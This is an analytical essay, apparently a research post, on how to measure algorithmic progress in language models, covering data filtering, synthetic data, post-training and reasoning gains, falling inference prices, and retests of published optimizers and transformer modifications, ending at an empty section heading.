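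### Benchmark scores and loss can disagree

Patel and Han could not compare their models by training loss, because each dataset contains different text, and easily predicted text gives a low loss whether or not it is useful for training. Benchmarks avoid this problem, but they can exaggerate the gain from better data. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied the most common kind of filter, which trains a classifier to distinguish a small high-quality collection from ordinary web text and keeps the web pages that most resemble the collection. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered more and more strictly.

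Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. Loss on the high-quality collection usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the collection worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. This happens because the classifier gives higher scores to documents unlike the ordinary web, and so gives lower scores to text like the ordinary-looking parts of the high-quality collection, which are less useful for the benchmarks.

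This limits how far Millidge's argument can explain the older estimates. Ho and colleagues derived their factor of 2.7 a year from perplexity on standard texts, which filtering of this kind may barely improve. Better data more plausibly explains the higher rates that later studies found with benchmarks.

Some data work does reduce loss, however. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a team based mainly at Meta used an existing language model to rewrite web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. When a third of the training text was rewritten this way, models with large data budgets reached the same loss on fixed test texts 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no better than training on web text, and training only on textbooks the model wrote from scratch was worse. *Physics of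 Language Models* (2026) suggests why rewriting might help. In earlier controlled tests, a model that had seen a fact 100 times in the same words often could not answer questions about it, but it could after seeing the fact in varied wordings.

The factor of 5 to 10 leaves out the compute spent on rewriting. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter generator needs about 9 × 10^20 FLOP to write 67 billion tokens, a third of the largest dataset that Kang and colleagues used. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on that dataset takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. If the speedup at this size were fivefold, including the compute for rewriting would reduce it to less than threefold. A developer can reuse the text to train later models, though, which spreads that compute across them.

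### A second measurement: DataComp-LM

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, compares training datasets under controlled conditions. Participants start from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text, choose what to keep, train models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters with standard recipes, and evaluate them on 53 tests. The organizers found that filtering the text with a trained model was key to a good dataset. Their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only 1 or 2% of the original text.

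*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a later study from Apple, provides a way to estimate the gain from this selection in terms of compute. The team trained more than 500 models with budgets of roughly 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. To match the data to benchmarks, they selected the web pages most similar to benchmark questions. On the average of ten benchmarks, training on these pages matched training on lightly filtered text with 4.7 times the compute, or on DCLM-Baseline with 1.8 times the compute. These figures imply that switching from lightly filtered text to DCLM-Baseline was itself equivalent to using about 2.6 times the compute.

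That is well below Patel and Han's factor of 12, but the comparisons differ. The Apple team started with data that had already been cleaned several times, and their comparison covers one step in data work rather than six years of it. Results also varied widely between tasks. In models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, DCLM-Baseline raised the MMLU score from 54.6 to 63.1, while scores on four of the other nine benchmarks fell slightly.

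The Apple study also gives some experimental support to Millidge's comparison with the Flynn effect. Models trained on pages selected to resemble the ten benchmarks scored best on those ten, but on 39 other tasks they scored 44.2, below the 46.3 of models trained on DCLM-Baseline. The gain also varied by test. When the matching pages came from a second pool of web text, the gain was equivalent to using 10.4 times the compute on ARC-Easy, but only 1.8 times on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

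### Does better data help large models less?

Patel and Han suspect that better data helps small models more, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. The Apple team found a trend in this direction. The best filter kept about 3% of the text at 10^20 FLOP and about 30% at 10^23.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a 670-million-token sample of the web with five filtered versions of it. Given enough passes through the text, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered one. Large enough models even benefited from extra pages with their words in random order, perhaps because such pages still show which words occur together.

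Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data will start to beat using a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite, and they extrapolate a long way from small dense models to reach it. Until then, they expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the constraint.

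Data still matters in comparisons at larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* cites runs in which Nvidia trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP per model. Average scores on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1, depending on which of three public datasets the model was trained on. This 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the architecture change that the paper tests. The paper's comparison covers only one such change, but each Nvidia run used almost 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest.

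### Should data work count as algorithmic progress?

A data filter is a procedure that its inventors can publish, just as they could publish an optimizer, and other developers can then run it on their own collections of web pages. In this respect, filtering is more like algorithmic progress than like buying new data from experts.

It is clearer to count data filtering as software progress but not as algorithmic progress. A new optimizer helps a model learn more from the same text, whereas a filter changes the text, and its benefit depends heavily on which tasks the developer has in mind. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* defines software progress differently, as reaching the same capabilities with less compute and less data. A filter that achieves more with fewer tokens would count under that definition, but collecting more text would not.

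Synthetic data is harder to classify because producing it takes compute. As with distillation, estimates of progress usually leave that compute out, and the resulting error could grow. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites efficiency gains of 6 to 9 times from data work and argues that open projects should devote at least 80% of their development compute to it. A project that did so could report a small training run while using at least five times as much compute in total.

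Whether progress looks slow depends on whether it includes better data. In Patel and Han's experiment, better recipes alone halved the compute needed every 39 months, slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Better recipes and data together halved it every 18 months, somewhat faster than Moore's law. Both rates are much slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate, partly because the experiment leaves out gains that appear only at large scale.

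The distinction also affects forecasts. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive must eventually stop producing gains. Further progress from better data would then require new text, written by people or models, which their experiment did not test.

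## What do training-efficiency figures leave out?

Most training-efficiency figures cover only pretraining. They make progress look slower than it is because they omit much of the improvement from post-training, the falling cost of running a finished model, and the engineering that makes larger training runs possible. Figures based on benchmark scores can instead overstate gains in training efficiency, because some of the improvement may come from using more computation per answer or from training on a stronger model's outputs.

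### Fourfold a year, or tenfold since 2018?

In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling by a factor of about 4 a year. He described a steady supply of improvements, many worth a factor of about 1.2, some worth 2 and a few worth 10. Steven Byrnes gave a much lower figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026. He estimated that improvements to core learning methods, apart from the transformer and its correct tuning, had raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allowed a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller refinements that Gundlach and colleagues had tested, and 2 for methods they had not tested.

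Byrnes puts all other progress into four more categories.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Mixture of experts, optimizers | Under 10x since 2018 |
| Long context | Compact attention memory | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimization for particular hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, spreading work over many chips | Perhaps 20x over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
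| Data | Text by paid experts, distillation | Large on benchmarks, but he has no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images, tools | Important, but hard to express as efficiency |

A factor of 4 every year would compound to about 16,000 in seven years, and Byrnes could not find anything close to that in the five categories. He suspects that Amodei counts some growth in compute twice. Suppose a company's training runs use 60% of its chips' peak speed. The company doubles its number of chips, and communication delays between them cut the figure to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers' work makes the cluster 1.5 times as productive, but the doubling of training compute already includes that improvement. Anyone who multiplies the doubling by 1.5 for better methods will report a threefold gain instead of a twofold one. The same mistake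 can occur when engineers adapt a training recipe to a new chip's low-precision arithmetic, because the chip's price per operation already reflects the saving.

One reader replied that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not in every year since 2018. This reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. If the rate had risen smoothly from the factor of 1.7 a year in OpenAI's 2020 study to 4, the seven-year total would still be about 800. Other readers thought Byrnes had defined the core methods too narrowly, since data filters are also algorithms, and human feedback and reasoning training let a small model match a larger one. Another asked whether the experiments behind his estimate were too small to detect gains that appear at scale. Byrnes agreed that the experiments probably contain errors. He had already raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10 after earlier comments.

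The two figures also seem to measure different things. Amodei gave his figure of 4 after complaining that the 2020 rate left out hardware and efficiency, so it is probably the yearly fall in cost rather than in FLOP. If chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year, as Byrnes assumes, a factor of about 3 remains for everything else. A cost figure leads to double counting only if a forecaster multiplies it by the growth in compute. The remaining factor of 3 is still far more than Byrnes's 1.3, and reinforcement learning can't explain the gap, because Amodei discusses it separately. Byrnes breaks his figure down but notes that he has never trained a language model, while Amodei, who knows his company's unpublished methods, gave no breakdown.

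### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat offers a partial test. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which comes to about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's announcement that nanochat reached a slightly higher average score than GPT-2 on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. The cost of matching GPT-2's score therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

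Byrnes's split of the 600 is a rough guess, and only the hardware factor rests on a separate estimate. The split implies the following yearly rates.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Factor per year | Share on a logarithmic scale | Reduces FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 | 33% | Yes |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 | 28% | No |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 1.26 | 25% | Yes |
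| Optimization for particular hardware | 2.5 | 1.14 | 14% | No |
| Total | 600 | 2.5 | 100% | |

On these numbers, FLOP fell 40-fold, or by a factor of 1.7 a year, and a FLOP-based estimate would miss 42% of the saving.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach divided an earlier stage of the same decline differently. He used Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2, which cost $672, and attributed a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and 3 to fewer FLOP, which leaves about 2.25 for better use of the chips. However, his calculation uses an H100 speed that is twice the chip's ordinary peak for 16-bit arithmetic. With the ordinary peak, the hardware factor would halve and the remainder would double to about 4.5.

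We can also estimate FLOP directly. If GPT-2 processed 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, training it took 6 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 10^11 = 9 × 10^20 FLOP. Nanochat's eight chips, running at half their 16-bit peak for three hours, would perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. That would be about a 20-fold reduction, leaving a factor of nearly 30 for hardware and engineering, twice what Byrnes allowed. Gundlach warns that the GPT-2 figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so Byrnes's split could still be right.

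The comparison shows how a cost can fall 2.5-fold a year while learning methods improve by only a quarter. It does not refute Amodei's guess, because it covers a model far smaller than today's leading ones, and the largest known gains grow with scale.

### Post-training and reasoning

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after pretraining. Using published results, they estimated that most of these techniques improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Some techniques required extra training, called fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

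Many of these gains were narrow, and some shifted compute from training to use. Having a second model pick the best of 100 candidate solutions improved results on a mathematics benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but each answer took 200 times as much compute to produce. Training on human instructions and preferences improved instruction-following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute, but brought no gain on many other language tests. Multiplying such figures together would not give a sensible general rate of progress.

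Reasoning models turned one of these techniques, working through a problem step by step, into something that developers train directly. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated what this was worth:

1. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models.
2. They paired a reasoning model with its likely predecessor, for example o1 with GPT-4o.
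3. They read off the pretraining compute that the older kind of model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score.
4. They divided this by the predecessor's actual training compute.

The gain for o1 was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Across models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10, although reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute. The choice of which model to compare with o1 is partly guesswork, since OpenAI has not said which model o1 came from.

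Training accounts for only part of this gain. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes a factor of about 3. Even that may overstate training's share, because Claude 3.7 with extended thinking turned off still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning it on multiplied the output by another factor of 10 to 20. An estimate that compares benchmark scores only with training compute ignores this extra computation, and so makes training look more efficient than it is.

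The gains are also uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's later *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, all weighted toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The exception was WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models' scores on its combined index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but developers were also using more compute for reinforcement learning, so the index doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

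Nobody has a good estimate of the yearly rate of progress in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it. The only direct figure Epoch AI found was an informal one from Anthropic, a factor of 3 a year, given without reasoning. This gap matters more as post-training grows. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

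### When more compute cannot close the gap

Reinforcement learning raises a further problem, because a better method may reach a score that the old one would never reach. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time comparing methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They described each method's success rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

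R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Calculating the last layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. During this training, one program generates answers while another updates the weights, and rounding errors make them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The higher precision removes much of this mismatch.

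This improvement has no single compute-equivalent gain. Suppose both versions start at 0.20 and have the same C_mid and a B of 2. The old version needs 1.3 times as much compute as the new one to reach a success rate of 0.40, 2.3 times as much to reach 0.50, and 4.4 times as much to reach 0.515. It cannot exceed 0.52 with any amount of compute. Researchers who measured the gain only at a low success rate would find a small reduction in compute and miss the main benefit.

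But a change's effect on the ceiling can depend on the rest of the recipe and on the model. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe and then removed them one at a time. Most versions had similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. The precision fix hardly mattered any more for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

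Ceilings are also hard to estimate from short runs. Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first half. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flattening typically appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Before that point, a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale fits well. The line's predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, while coding and planning were less predictable. Twofold is a short range compared with the extrapolations common in pretraining. Neither study gives an annual rate of improvement.

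### The falling price of running a model

Training figures also omit the cost of using a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast this cost fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. This is fairer than comparing prices per token alone, because reasoning models may cost less per token but use many more tokens.

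Among the models that offered the best value at their release, the price of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on competition mathematics. Part of that fall came from sellers cutting their profit margins. Counting only open-weight models, which any company can host, reduces this effect and gives a fall of about 4.6-fold a year on both benchmarks. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves a factor of about 3 a year, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. That estimate applies to the best-value models rather than the typical one, since the adjusted factors across all open-weight models were 0.85 and 1.9.

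The team calls the remaining factor of 3 algorithmic progress, but it includes better data and distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of it. A reader objected that distillation should give small models only a single boost, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that the price of a given score keeps falling as long as the models being distilled keep improving. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer, stronger Claude Opus may score the same as a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older Opus.

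Distillation could lower prices year after year, but Gundlach and colleagues did not measure how much of the decline it accounts for. An early case suggests that it reduces the compute needed to train a model much more than the compute needed to run it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT had 60% of the teacher's parameters, so processing each token still took about 60% as many operations.

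The price figure is close to Amodei's 4x a year and Ho and colleagues' 2.7x, but the similarity means little because the three figures describe different quantities. Forecasters also can't multiply the rates for training and use. A better training recipe often lets a smaller model do the same work, which reduces the compute needed for both, so multiplying the rates would count the same gain twice.

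Rising spending per answer makes progress on benchmarks look faster than it is at a fixed price. Among the best-value models, holding the cost of running the test constant removed about half of the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond, but less than a fifth on the mathematics and software benchmarks. The cost of running whichever model held the record still rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

### Long context, busy chips and stable training

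Some engineering lets developers perform more FLOP, or use a model on longer texts, without reducing the FLOP needed for a given result. The first kind appears in FLOP-based figures as growth in compute, and the second may not appear at all.

Memory is the main constraint on long context. A transformer runs many attention operations, or heads, side by side in each layer, and in the original design every head stores its own keys and values for every token. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, where each head stores a key and a value of 128 two-byte numbers each, needs about 2.6 megabytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens then takes 262 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of a standard H100. Chips that run out of memory sit idle or can't do the job at all.

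Multi-query attention, from 2019, makes all heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory but lowers quality. Later versions recovered most of the lost quality. In one, each group of eight heads shares a set, and the model above needs only 33 gigabytes. DeepSeek compresses the keys and values instead, and Amodei singled out its handling of this memory as particularly innovative. Another method, YaRN, adapts a model trained mainly on short texts to long ones with little additional training. Byrnes could not find an estimate of how much compute these improvements are equivalent to, and a loss measured on short passages would show almost none of their benefit.

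Keeping chips busy takes constant work that barely shows in the statistics. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader's comment written mostly by Claude in response to Byrnes's article, lists the share of peak speed that large training runs achieved. It was 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 in 2025. The share hardly rose, so an outside analyst would see only that the runs became larger. But holding the share steady on thousands of chips was an achievement, because communication between chips gets harder as clusters grow.

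Engineering that speeds up training without reducing FLOP now saves little at a fixed scale. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP used for each record and found that FLOP fell about 30-fold between 2024 and 2026, which is 1.6-fold a year if the starting program represents the methods of 2019. All other improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1. However, the starting program already used its chips well, and training on eight chips presents few of the difficulties of training on 32,000. Gundlach therefore regards much of this engineering as a way to make large models possible rather than to make small ones cheaper.

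Training-efficiency figures can also leave out the benefit of methods that keep training stable. Some of the reinforcement-learning methods that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a shorter comparison could have ranked them as highly as methods that kept working. Analysts also usually count only the compute used in the final, successful run, so a technique that prevents a large run from failing can save its developer millions of dollars without changing the measured rate of progress.

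## Do published improvements hold up when others test them?

Most published improvements to machine learning methods bring little or no benefit when other researchers compare them with a well-tuned older method. A few do hold up, and developers have made several of those part of their standard methods. Counting papers therefore overstates progress, but the high failure rate does not mean that progress is slow.

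### How a useless method can look better

A paper that proposes a method usually compares it with an existing one, the baseline. Both have hyperparameters, settings such as the step size that researchers choose before training. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, which can make the new method look better even when it isn't. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings of AdamW, the standard optimizer, on each of four small tasks. One setting picked at random gave an average loss during training 7.5% above that of the best setting, while the best of ten random picks came within 0.1%. Comparing AdamW at the best of ten random settings with AdamW at a single random setting would therefore show an improvement of about 7% on average.

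Selective reporting adds false gains. If researchers test 19 useless changes, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The same happens across a field when many groups try one idea each and only those with lucky results publish.

Weak baselines can also spread, because later authors copy an old method's published score instead of running the method again. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) describes a case from metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. A 2016 paper implemented two methods from 2006 badly, using only a small fraction of the available image comparisons and setting one parameter to 1 when the best value was about 0.1. Most later papers kept citing low scores that seem to come from that 2016 paper.

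### The earlier retests

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM with two newer recurrent networks. One was the recurrent highway network. The other, NAS, was the winner of an automated search through thousands of designs. A program tuned each network, using about 1,500 trials in a typical case. These are the perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection, for networks with about 24 million parameters (lower is better):

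| Network | Earlier published result | After similar tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 (2014) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (2016) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (2016) | 59.7 |

Differences above 1.0 were larger than the noise, so the oldest design did perform best. The choice of settings mattered more than the choice among the three networks. On a second dataset, the LSTM scored 65.9 with settings tuned for that dataset and 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank.

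The LSTM had improved, but the newer networks had no real advantage over it. Using the same weights for the input and output words improved the LSTM's score by about 5 points, and a better form of dropout improved it by about 6. Researchers had been crediting new architectures for gains that came from better training methods.

Published improvements held up less well in recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Once tuned, simple methods such as recommending what similar users had liked often beat six of those seven. On one dataset, suggesting the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for one of the neural methods. Ferrari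 Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the study in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* and found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

In metric learning, many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the 2006 contrastive loss. Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and tuning procedure, and kept the test images out of the tuning. They describe the resulting trend as roughly flat, which slightly understates the progress, though the gains were still very small for 13 years of work. The contrastive loss did best on one of the three datasets by the most familiar measure, but on photographs of cars the best newer method raised accuracy from 81.8% to 85.5%, which cuts errors by a fifth.

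### Changes to the transformer

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) is the retest most relevant to language models. The team, mostly at Google, built more than 40 variants of a 223-million-parameter transformer in one codebase and trained them with the same hyperparameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped usually were minor changes, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

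Fixed hyperparameters may have put the new variants at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues checked this with the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. They tried 25 configurations and lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer had reached 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

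A fair test on a small model in 2021 identified several changes that later proved useful. SwiGLU units, RMSNorm and mixture of experts all did well in it and are now common in leading models.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. Six modifications looked better than the baseline and six looked worse. Only two of the gains passed a stricter test that accounts for the number of comparisons. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

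However, the larger runs also suggest that the strict test missed some real gains. Seven promising modifications finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so a poor baseline run could have made all seven look better than they were. But repeated runs of the smaller baseline had varied by only about 0.2 points, so the larger run would have had to be unusually poor to account for these gains. They also used one training recipe throughout, which may explain why two methods failed here although their inventors had reported success in much larger models.

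### Optimizers after fair tuning

Optimizers are the best current example, because researchers have retested the same claims several times at increasing scale. Whereas AdamW sets the step weight by weight, Muon, a 2024 optimizer, treats the weights between two layers as a single matrix. It smooths the gradients into a matrix M, which can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ gives the strength of the update along each one. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ. All the strengths become about equal, so a few dominant directions no longer crowd out the rest. SOAP, a related method, rotates the gradient matrix so that its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, and then applies Adam's rule.

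Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list ten claimed speedups over AdamW: eight of 2x, one of 1.4x and one of 3x. They tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters:

1. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time until no change lowered the loss noticeably. They retuned the sensitive ones at larger sizes and extrapolated the best values to 1.2 billion parameters.
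2. They fitted a curve for AdamW's final loss as a function of the number of training tokens.
3. They read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival, and divided by the number the rival had used.

No speedup exceeded 1.4x. Muon and SOAP reached about 1.3x on the smaller models but only 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average benchmark score was 67.0, compared with 67.2 for AdamW.

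Much of the speedup missing from the retest can be traced to AdamW's step size, which many earlier papers had taken from the GPT-3 recipe. Correcting it made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers. SOAP's inventors had tuned their baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4x was among the closest to the retest result.

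Wen and colleagues predicted from the downward trend that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but later experiments suggest otherwise. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, with runs on trillions of tokens. Both Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working when each update averaged over as many as 100 million tokens, while AdamW deteriorated. Such large batches let developers spread a run over more chips, so some of the benefit is shorter training time rather than fewer FLOP.

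Poor tuning may partly explain the shrinking gain. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that optimizers of this kind stay close to 1.4x faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if their settings are scaled correctly with model size. The advantage quickly disappears if the scaling is wrong.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, reached a similar result with a different method. Standard recipes shrink all weights slightly at every step, which indirectly determines how far each update rotates them. The team instead fixed the overall size of each weight matrix and each update. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's speedup from about 1.1x to between 1.2x and 1.3x, which shows that poor tuning can hide real gains as well as create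 false ones. The advantage grew with longer training.

Benchmark results are also less settled than the scores of 67.0 and 67.2 suggest. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), 1.2-billion-parameter models pretrained with Muon and then fine-tuned solved up to 33.8% of a set of school math problems, compared with 27.8% for those pretrained with AdamW.

Whether an improvement holds up also depends on whether the methods are compared on equal data or equal training time. In Akhtar and colleagues' tests, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs on equal data. With equal training time, AdamW was 3 to 7% better on the two language models, because the unoptimized Muon code spent more than half its time on the optimizer. Those models had at most 34 million parameters, and optimized code can reduce the overhead to under 10%.

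Even by the favorable figures, optimizers have improved slowly. Adam dates from 2014 and Muon from 2024, so a gain of 1.1x to 1.4x over those ten years is 1 to 3% a year.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers choose the baselines for their own papers, but in the NanoGPT speedrun the baseline is the fastest program anyone has submitted for the same eight chips. Entrants must train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, and repeat the run often enough to show that it reaches this target reliably. The starting record, from May 2024, was 45 minutes, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

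*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds about nine months later. The latest figure, under 90 seconds, comes from a weaker source, *NanoGPT Speedrun*, an AI-generated description of the project from around April 2026. That would be a 30-fold reduction in two years, in line with Gundlach's estimate of the reduction in FLOP.

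A better step size and rotary position encoding first cut training time from 45 to 31 minutes, partly because the baseline was weak. Muon then brought it down to 25. A group of changes that included squared rectified units and normalized queries and keys took it from 22 minutes to 15, and a more efficient way of computing attention later took it from 7 to 5. But most records were small improvements. Entrants needed about twenty records to get from 45 minutes to 3, so the average record was only about 15% faster than the one before.

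A separate track of the competition fixes the model and data and counts training steps, which isolates the optimizer. Wen and colleagues report that AdamW needed 5,625 steps on this track and Muon needed 3,325. This 1.7x advantage is larger than any in the 2025 retest, perhaps because the AdamW figure comes from a single run while the Muon entry was tuned.

Tuning does not explain all the progress. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let AI agents compete in the speedrun. The agents were very good at searching for settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new records from humans to keep improving.

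The speedrun is good evidence that many small improvements can add up, but only for one small model and one target. A change that helps at 124 million parameters counts fully in the speedrun even if it does nothing at 100 billion, and a run of a few minutes is too short to show instability that appears after weeks. Some evidence suggests that the methods do transfer to larger models. Two of them, squared rectified units and normalized queries and keys, were among the seven modifications that beat Zhao and colleagues' baseline at 3 billion parameters.

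### Does phantom progress mean slow progress?

The retests do support the skeptics on two points. A long list of published improvements is weak evidence of how fast a field is moving, and some parts of machine learning, including metric learning and optimizers, have advanced slowly. Multiplying the gains claimed in papers greatly overestimates progress. The published factors that Gundlach and colleagues borrowed for better data and tokenizers warrant caution for the same reason.

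False claims do not inflate the several-fold yearly rates of progress that analysts derive from released models, because a useless technique does not improve a model's performance for a given amount of compute. And when a retest shows that an old method works twice as well with the right step size, everyone who had been using the wrong one can get the same results with less compute.

Progress can be fast despite a high failure rate, as long as developers can find the proposals that work. If 900 of a year's 1,000 proposals were worthless, but the other 100 each saved developers 1% and didn't interfere with one another, the savings would multiply to a factor of 2.7. In practice improvements overlap, as the Gundlach ablations showed, so the total would be smaller.

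Retests also cover only the methods that researchers think to include. Melis and colleagues' defense of the LSTM, published in July 2017, did not test the transformer, which had appeared one month earlier.

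## How long does a published technique take to be adopted?

Seven of eight techniques that helped shape today's language models appeared in another developer's major model within a year of publication. The eighth, the sparse mixture of experts, took more than four years. The median lag for all eight was about eight months. These figures cover only successful techniques whose use developers disclosed, so they indicate how fast good published ideas can spread rather than what happens to a typical paper.

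### Three dates for eight techniques

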